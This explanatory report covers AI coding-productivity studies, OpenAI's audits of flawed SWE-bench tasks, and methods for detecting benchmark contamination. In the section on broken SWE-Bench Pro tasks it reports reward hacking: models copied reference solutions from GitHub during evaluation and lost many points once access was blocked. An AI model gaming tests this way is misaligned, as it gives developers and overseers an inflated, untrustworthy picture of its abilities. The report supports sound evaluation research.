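These studies found anything from a 19% slowdown to a 180% increase, and all of them could be right.

| Study | Period | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | Feb–June 2025 | Tasks with and without AI, at random | 19% more time per task |
| METR's second trial | From Aug 2025 | Tasks with and without AI, at random | 4–18% less time per task, unreliable |
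| He and colleagues | Jan 2024–Apr 2026 | Developers before and after adoption | About 1.5 times the pull requests |
| Chen and Stratton | Jan 2021–Mar 2026 | Firms that adopted earlier, later or never | 23% more pull requests, no clear rise in finished work |
| Demirer and colleagues | 2022–2026 | Adopters and similar developers a year earlier | 180% more commits, 30% more releases |

The tools changed a great deal between early 2025 and 2026, and so did people's skill with them. A trial lasting a few months would measure the 12% that He and colleagues saw at the start but miss most of what came later. The age of the code also matters. In the company they studied, AI raised output by 44% in codebases created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect was not statistically significant. METR's first trial used mature projects that the developers already knew well, which is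 probably where AI was least useful.

Chen and Stratton's numbers are lower partly because they average over whole firms. If 40% of a firm's engineers use an agent and each opens 60% more pull requests, the firm's total rises by 24%. Demirer and colleagues measured only developers who had adopted the tools.

The studies seem to conflict mostly because they measured different outcomes. Pull requests rose in all three large studies, but the two that also measured finished work or releases found that these rose much less. An engineer could therefore truthfully report writing several times as much code even if the firm's customers have noticed no difference.

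### Tasks that agents finish without help

OpenAI has published a more informative kind of figure. Its November 2026 report OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed the research tasks that staff gave them without any human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results by how long a person would have needed:

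| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates also varied by type of task. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

Unlike a share of code, such a figure has a failure rate, a level of difficulty and a condition for success. It also allows a rough estimate of the time saved. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, that instructing the agent and checking its work takes half an hour, and that the person must start from scratch whenever the agent fails. The expected time is then

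0.5 + (1 − s) × 3 hours

where s is the agent's success rate. At 23% this comes to 2.8 hours, a saving of 6%. At 46% it comes to 2.1 hours, a saving of 29%. Doubling the success rate thus makes the agent almost five times as useful. At 79% the saving is 62%, but at 25% it is only 8%, and below 17% the researcher would do better to work alone. These sums assume that the researcher recognises every failure, which is the job that reviewers in the other studies were struggling to keep up with.

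The main weakness is that OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to delegate. If a team delegated only the two types of task above, and a quarter of them were monitoring, agents would succeed 38.5% of the time. If half were monitoring, the same agents would succeed 52% of the time. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed what they delegate, so some of the rise since March could reflect better choices of task.

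Even careful figures lose detail in a headline. Udinmwen (2026) put the best result in the title, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. The article's summary restated the worst as a failure rate, saying that agents "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks". But OpenAI counted only tasks completed without intervention, so that 75% may include some that an agent finished after a person stepped in.

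The success rate also leaves out work that researchers never delegated. Anthropic has tried to measure AI's share of all the work. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, with each task weighted by the time people would spend on it. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude itself produced some of the ratings behind the figure.

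## Two coding benchmarks that OpenAI stopped recommending

Every model attempts the same tasks on a benchmark, whereas OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to delegate. The usual software benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI helped create in August 2024 and stopped reporting in February 2026. OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. Its audits of the two benchmarks found some faults that lower scores and others that raise them.

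### How SWE-bench works

The original SWE-bench dates from 2023 and has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on a GitHub issue that a programmer later resolved with a pull request. An issue is a message that reports a fault or asks for a feature. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, then edits the code without seeing the tests that will grade it.

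Some of those tests fail on the old code and should pass once the model has fixed the issue. Others passed before the fix and must still pass, to show that the model hasn't broken anything else. The model solves the task only if every test passes.

Programmers had already written the tests for their own projects, so grading takes very little work. But they wrote each test to check one particular fix, often after a discussion that the model can't see. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that a function ignored its `copy` setting. The programmers decided to retire the setting, and the test requires a warning about this in the exact words they agreed on while discussing the fix. A model that made the setting work would fail, and it could hardly guess the wording.

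### From 1,699 tasks to 500

To remove such tasks, OpenAI worked with the benchmark's makers and 93 Python developers, who reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers separately gave each task two ratings from 0 to 3, one for how vague the issue was and one for how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded any task that at least one developer rated 2 or 3 on either question, or that had some other major fault.

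This removed 68.3% of the tasks and left about 539. From these, OpenAI kept as many as possible of the tasks that would take a developer more than an hour, then chose the rest at random to reach 500. Even so, only 45 of the 500 would take over an hour, and 196 would take less than 15 minutes.

GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench Verified had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if many of the discarded tasks had been impossible. As early as 2024, OpenAI warned that models had probably seen the tasks in training, because the tasks came from public code.

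### The tasks that o3 kept failing

Progress had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limits or to flaws in the tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every flaw they reported.

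The reviewers found material flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks (35.5%), the tests were too narrow because they required implementation details the issue never mentioned. In 26 tasks (18.8%), the tests were too wide because they checked for functionality the model had not been asked to add. The other seven flawed tasks had miscellaneous faults.

The task pylint-4551 has a narrow test. Pylint checks Python code, and its component pyreverse draws diagrams of a program's structure. The issue asks for pyreverse to read type hints, which are notes that state what kind of value a variable holds. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports it by name. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function gets an import error before the tests run.

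In sympy-18199 the tests are too wide. SymPy is a mathematics library, and its function `nthroot_mod` looks for values of x that satisfy

xⁿ = a (mod p)

which means that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If a is a multiple of p, then x = 0 is a solution, but the function left it out. The issue gives the case a = 17 × 17, n = 5 and p = 17. The original pull request fixed this fault and two others, and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only the missing zero. OpenAI found that models often fixed what the task described and then failed the tests for the other two.

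### A share of the failures, not of the benchmark

OpenAI's 59.4% is the share of flawed tasks among 138 that it picked because a strong model had trouble with them, not among all the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Flawed tasks are bound to be more common in such a selection. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the full 500, which leaves 418 tasks, or 83.6%, without a fault of this kind. The best score at the time was 80.9%, less than three points below that, so the benchmark looked close to saturation.

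The 83.6% isn't a strict upper limit, though. OpenAI describes the flawed tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", and its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. If all 31 were among the 82, they added 6.2 points to its score. Suppose another model solves 400 of the 500 tasks, including those 31. It has solved 369 of the 418 fair tasks, or 88%, and has 49 left, whereas a strict limit of 83.6% would leave only 18.

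The audit was also poorly suited to finding tests that accept wrong solutions, because these would mostly be in the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably, which OpenAI didn't review. The 16.4% therefore estimates only the share of tasks that hold scores down, and the total share of faulty tasks is probably higher. Epoch AI had earlier put the error rate at 5–10%, but now labels the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*.

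The 82 flawed tasks got past three reviewers, any one of whom could have removed a task, probably because narrow tests are hard to spot by reading. A reviewer who compares the original fix with its test sees that they match. The problem appears only when somebody writes a different, equally good solution and it fails the test, and in 2024 models rarely produced such solutions for the harder tasks.

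### What the models had memorised

OpenAI's other complaint was contamination, which it first noticed in the 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 had solved. In one of them, django-14725, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter and a correct guess that Django had introduced it around version 4.1. That information comes from release notes published after the fix, so a programmer working on the issue at the time could not have read it.

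OpenAI then probed GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview for memorised material. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, tests and gold patch, the original human-written fix. GPT-5 had 15 turns to get the model under test to reveal details of the task, and could adapt its approach as it went. It could also write the opening words of the other model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information the reply had revealed. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself, and OpenAI reviewed the published examples by hand.

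All three models reproduced material from some tasks. GPT-5.2 got a hint about a missing username and wrote the gold patch's new condition exactly, including a check for a missing password that the hint didn't mention. Gemini 3 Flash got only a task's ID and produced the substance of the issue, the corrected pattern for valid usernames and nearly exact line numbers. Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment and several lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word. But the fix was to delete those lines, so a model taking the test would have been given them anyway. This example is better evidence that Opus 4.5 had memorised the project than that it had memorised the answer.

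The probe can't show how much memorization raised the models' scores. OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks produced strong evidence, so readers don't know whether the examples are typical. A model that reproduces a fix after 15 turns of prompting may not do so when given the issue and a folder of code. It may also be able to solve the same task without relying on memory. Measuring the effect would require comparable tasks that could not have been in the models' training data.

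Memorization probably matters most where the tests are unfair. A model that has memorized the name `get_annotation` can pass the Pylint task, while a model that is better at programming but has never seen the fix will probably fail. OpenAI says it found evidence of this advantage but doesn't quantify it.

OpenAI had some interest in retiring a benchmark on which a rival, Anthropic, had the top score. But it was criticising a dataset it had helped to build, and it also published evidence against its own model.

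### SWE-Bench Pro and the second audit

As a replacement, OpenAI recommended *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the data company Scale AI with 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. Deng and colleagues published 731 of the tasks and kept 858 private to check for overfitting later. The remaining 276 come from codebases that Scale AI bought from start-ups. The public tasks come from projects with copyleft licences, which restrict commercial reuse. The researchers expected these licences to keep the code out of companies' training data.

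They also tried to prevent the problem seen in the Pylint task. Each task includes a list of requirements written by a person and any specific names the tests depend on. GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with these additions and 8.4% without them.

OpenAI ran its memory probe on SWE-Bench Pro and found fewer and milder cases of contamination. No model reproduced a complete gold patch word for word. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI recommended the benchmark's public tasks to other developers.

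The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, urged developers not to switch. Its author had used Claude to help audit 100 random tasks and found that many of the tests barely checked the requested feature. In a task from the forum software NodeBB, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply one. Another task, from the program flipt, requires a wrong answer. The number 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so a check for "is not one of" should return true, but the test expects false because the project's code had a bug when its programmers wrote the test.

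OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about five months later. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running tests and studying failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task.

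| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro (public) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed closely | 138 | 286 |
| Judged flawed | 82 | 200 by agents and a researcher, 249 by engineers |
| Share of reviewed tasks | 59.4% | 70% or 87% |
| Share of the benchmark | 16.4% | 27.4% or 34.1% |

OpenAI summarized this as roughly 30% of the benchmark, which, unlike the 59.4%, is a share of all the tasks. The figure could be too low, since neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed. It could also be somewhat too high, because the reviewers saw only tasks already suspected of being faulty, and OpenAI reports no check of how often they would have found fault with ordinary tasks.

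The faults included narrow tests, which OpenAI now called overly strict tests, and wide tests, which it now called underspecified prompts. It added misleading prompts, which point the model towards the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives the example of a task from Open Library, an online book catalogue, in which the instructions ask for one space and the hidden test expects two. The last category was low-coverage tests, which check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution can pass. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

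OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and did not name a replacement.

### How a model can score 80% when 30% of the tasks are broken

A score of 80.3% means about 587 solved tasks, more than the number of sound ones. Some broken tasks must therefore be possible to pass, and OpenAI's counts give a minimum:

| | Agents and researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Sound tasks | 531 | 482 |
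| Score for solving every sound task and no others | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Broken tasks the top model must have passed | at least 56 | at least 105 |
| Those with low-coverage tests | 30 | 69 |
| Passes that low coverage can't explain | at least 26 | at least 36 |

The rest of the explanation is inference, because OpenAI hasn't published which broken tasks the model passed. Weak tests account for many of the passes. A model might also guess an unstated requirement, for instance by following the naming conventions in nearby code. It might remember the original fix from training, or find it during the test.

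There is good evidence for the last of these. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a post by the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain reports that Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0% on SWE-Bench Pro when it could no longer reach published fixes. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), by the benchmark's makers, reports that one leading model copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the evaluators blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks, which lowered its score by nearly 16 points. But that is still two-thirds of them, so copying doesn't prove that a model was unable to do the work.

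An outside check of the grader also suggests that 80.3% was more than honest work could earn. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports a test by Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark. Datacurve took 30 random tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, ran ten model configurations on them and had a language model judge the solutions. The benchmark's tests rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. If a model's true success rate is t, its expected score is then

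0.76t + 0.085(1 − t)

Even a perfect model would score only 76%. Thirty tasks are too few for a precise estimate, and the judge may have made mistakes, but the figure is consistent with OpenAI's counts.

The rise to 80.3% also looks steeper than it was. The starting figure of 23.3% is GPT-5's score at medium effort, in a run where Deng and colleagues stopped each attempt after 50 steps or $2 of spending. At high effort, GPT-5 scored 25.9% under the same limits and 41.8% in a later run for which they mention no spending limit. Measured from the best score in that later run, Claude Sonnet 4.5's 43.6%, the rise is 37 points instead of 57.

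### Harder tasks or leaked answers

When SWE-Bench Pro appeared, Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro Public* reported that the top models scored about 23% on the new benchmark, compared with more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified. The two sets of tasks are far too different for the drop of nearly 50 points to measure how much contamination had inflated the older scores.

SWE-Bench Pro's gold patches average 107 lines across four files, and every one changes at least ten lines. In SWE-bench Verified, 161 of the 500 fixes change only one or two lines. *One to More, More to One* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, reports that 87.0% of SWE-bench Verified tasks are bug fixes and 86.2% involve a single file. In SWE-Bench Pro, only 47.3% are bug fixes, and 59.2% require changes across several modules. SWE-bench Verified is all Python, while SWE-Bench Pro also includes Go, JavaScript and TypeScript.

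The spending limit explains another part of the drop, since GPT-5 gained 16 points in the later run. A larger share of broken tasks probably also lowered the score. Contamination may have contributed, but nobody can measure its effect by subtracting one score from the other.

The tasks from start-ups' private code offer a better comparison, because they have the same format and the models are very unlikely to have seen them. GPT-5 at high effort solved 15.7% of these. That is 10 points below its score on the public tasks with the spending limit and 26 points below its later score. Deng and colleagues don't state which conditions applied to the private set. They attribute the lower scores to the difficulty of commercial codebases, but leaked answers to the public tasks would produce the same pattern.

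### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Both audits checked whether the tests grade working code correctly. A project's maintainers, the programmers who decide what enters its codebase, also care whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to 95 issues. The solutions came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers weren't told who or what had written the code.

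The maintainers also reviewed 47 gold patches, which the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. Reviewers evidently differ, and standards may have changed, so METR divided every model's approval rate by 68%. A model with 34% approval, for example, scores 50% after the adjustment. The maintainers' adjusted scores averaged 24 points below the benchmark's, with a standard error of 2.7, compared with 35 points below before the adjustment. Even allowing for the reviewers' inconsistency, roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests would not have been good enough to merge.

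Maintainers rejected some of the code for its style, a particular weakness of GPT-5. In other rejections, they found that the code broke something else or did not fix the issue, although it had passed every test. SWE-bench Verified therefore also has weak tests, which OpenAI's first audit was unlikely to find.

METR doesn't conclude that the models can't write mergeable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer normally revises a pull request after review. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks they would usually run. METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models. The study doesn't cover models released after September 2025, which may write cleaner code.

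METR also showed the maintainers some solutions that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a solution worth merging. This seems to contradict OpenAI, which found unfair tests in more than half of the tasks it audited, but two differences probably explain most of the gap. OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model had failed repeatedly, whereas the older models in METR's study failed many fair tasks because their solutions were wrong. OpenAI's reviewers also asked whether a correct solution could fail the tests, whereas a maintainer may reject a correct solution because it is badly written. In addition, METR didn't choose the 27 issues at random.

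### Repairs and replacements

Scale AI responded in October 2026 with a revised version of the public tasks. Dan and colleagues used AI agents to look for faults and had 23 engineers judge them. The engineers spent 404 hours on the work. When an unclear instruction was rewritten, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or the gold patch had to solve the task from the new text alone. The team repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, which left 642 in the revised version.

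| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions don't state | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instructions give away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 |
| Faulty grading software or setup | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The 480 changed tasks make up 66% of the original set, more than twice OpenAI's estimate of 30%. About half of them had faults only in the grading software or setup, such as a script that ran a project's entire test suite instead of the relevant part. The first four rows of the table add up to 212 tasks, or 29%, which is close to OpenAI's estimate, although the two teams sorted the faults differently.

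On the revised tasks, with access to published fixes blocked, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% and the weakest of the 11 systems tested solves 87.2%. The improvement comes partly from newer models, partly from the removal of 89 bad tasks and partly from repairs to others. In one task, the instructions didn't say that an application called "Sample.app" should appear in the results as "Sample". Every earlier configuration failed it, and all five systems that Dan and colleagues report for this task passed once the instructions included that detail. Flaws in the tasks apparently caused many of the failures on the old version.

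The best models now saturate the new version, and Dan and colleagues write that small differences among them "are not capability differences". They picked out 51 harder tasks on which scores still range from 52.9% to 98.0%. They acknowledge that blocking the internet doesn't remove what a model memorised in training, and that the public fixes are all older than the models they tested.

Another team had meanwhile produced a repaired version, SWE-Bench Pro Verified. Dan and colleagues report that when that team blocked the leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes.

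Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026, before OpenAI's second audit, because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. It switched to Datacurve's DeepSWE, which has 113 tasks written from scratch and, according to Epoch AI, hand-written graders that check what the program does instead of how the model wrote it. The Decoder reports that the switch raised GPT-5.5's index score from 65 to 76, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 73. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), an August report on a Chinese model, still included a SWE-Bench Pro score, but the developers had altered the test setup so that the model couldn't find the answers in the project's history.

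Other developers have moved closer to METR's question of whether anyone would merge the code. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduces a benchmark that grades whether code is fit to merge, building on a method in which open-source maintainers wrote the criteria. A solution that fails an essential criterion gets zero. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 45.5% and Gemini 4 Argon 26.3%, a gap of 19 points, compared with 7 on the previous version. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in its claim that such work is "far from solved".

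Ganhotra (2026) proposes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every published leaderboard should have an audit trail. The trail would include the results of any audit, the hidden requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, that subset could be the 418 tasks left after removing the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers found flawed.

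## Testing for contamination with new questions

OpenAI's memory probe showed that leading models had memorised some SWE-bench fixes, but not how much this had raised their scores. The cleanest way to find out is to write new questions that are as hard as the old ones and compare a model's scores on the two sets. No model can have seen the new questions in training, so if a model does much worse on them, part of its old score probably came from familiarity with the old questions.

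### GSM1k

The founding case for language models is *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024), which studied GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that OpenAI published in 2021. By 2024, the top models were scoring over 95% on it. The researchers, at Scale AI, had people write a matching set, GSM1k, without help from any language model.

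Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve and wrote a new one that took as many, using only basic arithmetic. Other people then solved the new problems without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers discarded any problem where the two answers differed. After a further audit, 1,375 of the original 2,108 problems remained. The researchers dropped another 170 so that the answers to the new problems were about as large as those in GSM8K, because models make more mistakes with large numbers.

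They also checked whether the new problems were harder. Nineteen people tried to pick out the one new problem in a group of five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.07 from the old set and 4.36 from the new one, GSM1k. Those totals, about 57 and 61 problems, are too small to rule out a small difference in difficulty, but they give no sign that GSM1k was harder.

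The models with the largest drops scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models dropped at almost every size and version, while the GPT, Gemini and Claude models dropped little or not at all. With roughly 1,200 questions in each set and a score near 80%, the gap has a margin of error of about 3 points either way. A 2-point drop in one model could therefore be chance, but chance is an unlikely explanation for drops across a whole family of models.

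The leading developers may have kept GSM8K out of their training data more carefully, or their models may have been good enough to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't fall, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. The models whose scores fell could also do arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which is more than 25 times its size.

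To test closed models on GSM1k, Zhang and colleagues had to send the questions to the models' developers, so they held some problems back in case of a leak. They also committed to publishing the set by June 2025, when they expected school arithmetic to be too easy to distinguish between new models.

### Sorting questions by date

Writing matched questions is slow and expensive, but programming and maths contests produce new questions all the time. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects problems from three programming contest sites and records when each appeared. A model can't have trained on a problem that came out after the model's training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. A sharp fall in its score on problems released after that date therefore suggests contamination.

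DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model solved about 60% of the problems that the site LeetCode published in May 2023, but almost none from September, the month DeepSeek released its models. The test set has only about 18 LeetCode problems per month, so a monthly score of 60% has a margin of error of about 23 points either way, but chance can't plausibly explain so large a fall. Harder contests are also an unlikely explanation, because several other companies' models showed no such fall. DeepSeek's models stayed fairly steady on problems from AtCoder, another site in the set, which suggests that their training data included LeetCode's problems in particular.

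A smaller drop is harder to interpret. Mistral's Codestral solved 36.5% of the problems from before February 2024 and 28.3% of the later ones. If the 511 problems then in the set were spread evenly over the months, the margin of error on the difference is about 9 points, so the 8-point drop could be due to chance.

Sets of questions with known release dates also become less useful for testing contamination as newer models train on later data. According to *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, version 6 of LiveCodeBench has 1,055 problems, the latest from April 2025. If a model's training data runs into 2026, it could include all of them.

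### Gaps in newer models

*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) compared models' results on the 2024 and 2025 problems from AIME and HMMT, two American maths contests for school students. Because the contests vary in difficulty from year to year, it used human contestants' results as a baseline. Without contamination, a model should reach about the same human percentile on the 2024 problems as on the 2025 ones. Many models scored 10 to 20 points above that prediction on AIME 2024, and QwQ-32B-Preview scored about 40 points above it. The excess was much smaller on HMMT, which is less well known.

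AIME has only 30 problems a year, so 10 percentage points is three problems. Every model faced the same problems, so a few problems that suited models better than people would have raised all the 2024 scores together. The agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, although this wouldn't explain why QwQ stood out so much.

The questions in new contests aren't always new, either. Balunovic and colleagues found that 8 problems from AIME 2025 were already online in similar form, though these were mostly easy and made little difference to the results. GPT-5, which had the highest average on four 2025 contests, was released after they took place, so the contest dates don't rule out contamination for that model.

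*VeRA* (2026) used matched questions that take less work to produce. It turned each problem into a template that could generate versions with new numbers and the correct answers. It tested 16 models on AIME problems and on Beyond-AIME, a similarly hard but much less widely used set. Between the original problems and the new versions, scores fell 13.2 points more on AIME than on Beyond-AIME, and the drop was larger on AIME for all 16 models. If the new numbers had only made the calculations harder, scores should have fallen on both sets. On another benchmark, the average score hardly changed, and 15 of the 16 models did slightly better on the new versions.

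The latest figures for coding agents involve Datacurve's benchmark DeepSWE. Epoch AI notes that Datacurve tried to limit contamination by never submitting its solutions to the public projects that the tasks use. In October, Gavin Lo and Justin Lo released MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, repeated the comparison with two Chinese models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. However, the changed tasks may also be harder, which would lower both models' scores by similar amounts, and the comparison doesn't control for this.

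Evidence of contamination is stronger when a model states a rule that it could not have read in the task. Qin and colleagues gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 63 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0 and looked for cases where it stated a rule from the hidden tests. An automatic judge found this on nine tasks, compared with one for the earlier Kimi K3. When asked to list its instructions for harmonising a tune, K3.1 Pro gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. Vocal ranges are standard textbook material, which weakens this example. But Qin and colleagues also cite Schaeffer and Räuker, who edited a task to contradict one of the hidden rules and found that the model still followed the old rule.

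Keeping a benchmark private doesn't always prevent contamination. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) gives the example of a private clinical genomics test that draws on published case reports. A model's training data may include those reports even though nobody has leaked the questions.

### Searching for traces of the old questions

Some methods of checking for contamination need no new questions. Anyone who has the training data can search it for the text of the test, as OpenAI did for GPT-4's exams in 2023. Such a search can miss paraphrases. It can also miss translations, which may share no long string of characters with the original.

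Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much such searches miss. They searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", texts that set the same task in other words or contain the idea needed to solve it. The search covered a 1% sample of the data from the first training stage and all the data from the later stages. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a harder set from the contest site Codeforces.

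Of the developers' filters tested, the best was the 50-character match that OpenAI used for GPT-4, which removed only 6.5% of the Codeforces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP ones. All the filters combined removed 10.9% and 0.6%. But some of these duplicates are hardly leaks. One MBPP exercise is to flatten a nested list, which programmers do so often that any large collection of code will contain the answer.

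Searching for near matches can reveal possible contamination that exact searches miss. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), which describes a tool for finding near matches in very large collections of text, lists 36 suspect test items that only the looser search flagged. Developers can overlook even exact copies. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in Olmo's training data. Olmo's developers have since fixed the error.

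Benchmark makers sometimes put a unique random string in every file of a test so that developers can find those files in their training data and delete them. This fails if developers don't filter for the string, or if somebody copies the questions to another page without it. A model that can recite the string was probably trained on one of the files or on a page quoting the string, but a model that can't may still have been trained on the questions.

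Likelihood tests examine the model instead of the data. They measure how predictable the model finds the text of a question:

average log-likelihood = (1/c) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the next piece of text, p is the probability the model gave it based on everything before it, and c is the number of characters. A value close to zero means that the model predicted the text well, perhaps because the text was in its training data or because the question resembles thousands of others.

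Zhang and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.36 between this measure on GSM8K and how far a model's score fell on GSM1k. For example, GSM8K was very predictable to the Llemma models, and their developers had found a few of its problems in the training data, yet their scores barely fell. A version of Mistral that other researchers had trained for maths had one of the largest falls, though GSM8K was fairly hard for it to predict. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it had learned the correct reasoning for GSM8K problems in training without seeing the problems themselves.

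A related test hides a part of the question that nobody could work out from the rest and asks the model to supply it. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all supplied the hidden part correctly more often for existing benchmarks than for newly generated questions. These models therefore probably remember parts of the old benchmarks, though the test doesn't measure how much that raises their scores.

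Qin and colleagues got some models to recite whole tests. They gave four open base models, which have had only the first stage of training, a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out other questions from the same test, in order and with the correct answers. It even reproduced the misspelling "examble" from HumanEval, OpenAI's 2021 set of 164 programming problems. Qin and colleagues then marked every recited item wrong and recalculated the scores:

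| Benchmark | Items ERNIE recited | Original score | Score with recited items marked wrong | Score on the other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100.0% | 3.7% | 100% (6 items) |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | 86% |

The last column is calculated from the others. On the GSM8K items it hadn't recited, for example, ERNIE got 17.2 of a possible 19.9 percentage points, or 86%. Its original score on the whole test was 91%, so the recalculated scores greatly understate what it can do. The difference suggests that memorising GSM8K questions added about 5 points, whereas the recalculation removes 74. The true effect could be larger, because ERNIE may have seen the other items too without reciting them.

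Across 20 benchmarks, the recalculation cut ERNIE's average from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last of the four models. DeepSeek's and Tencent's base models each lost less than 2 points.

### What a gap means

In a simplified form, the two scores in a matched-question test are

old = a + s + m
new = a + s − h

where a is the score the model would get without any special preparation, s is the gain from practice on similar questions, m is the gain from having seen these exact questions, and h is how much harder the new ones are. Subtracting gives

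gap = m + h

A gap between scores on old and new questions may come from memorised questions or from harder new ones. Zhang and colleagues used human solvers to check whether the new questions were harder, and *VeRA* used a less familiar benchmark. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, compares the drop in an agent's score on hidden cases with the drop for the best-known designs on the same cases. On one task about concrete buildings, the agents' scores dropped by 0.107 more on the scoring scale than those of the best-known designs (95% interval 0.019 to 0.187). About half of that extra drop was associated with building size, which counted for more in the hidden cases.

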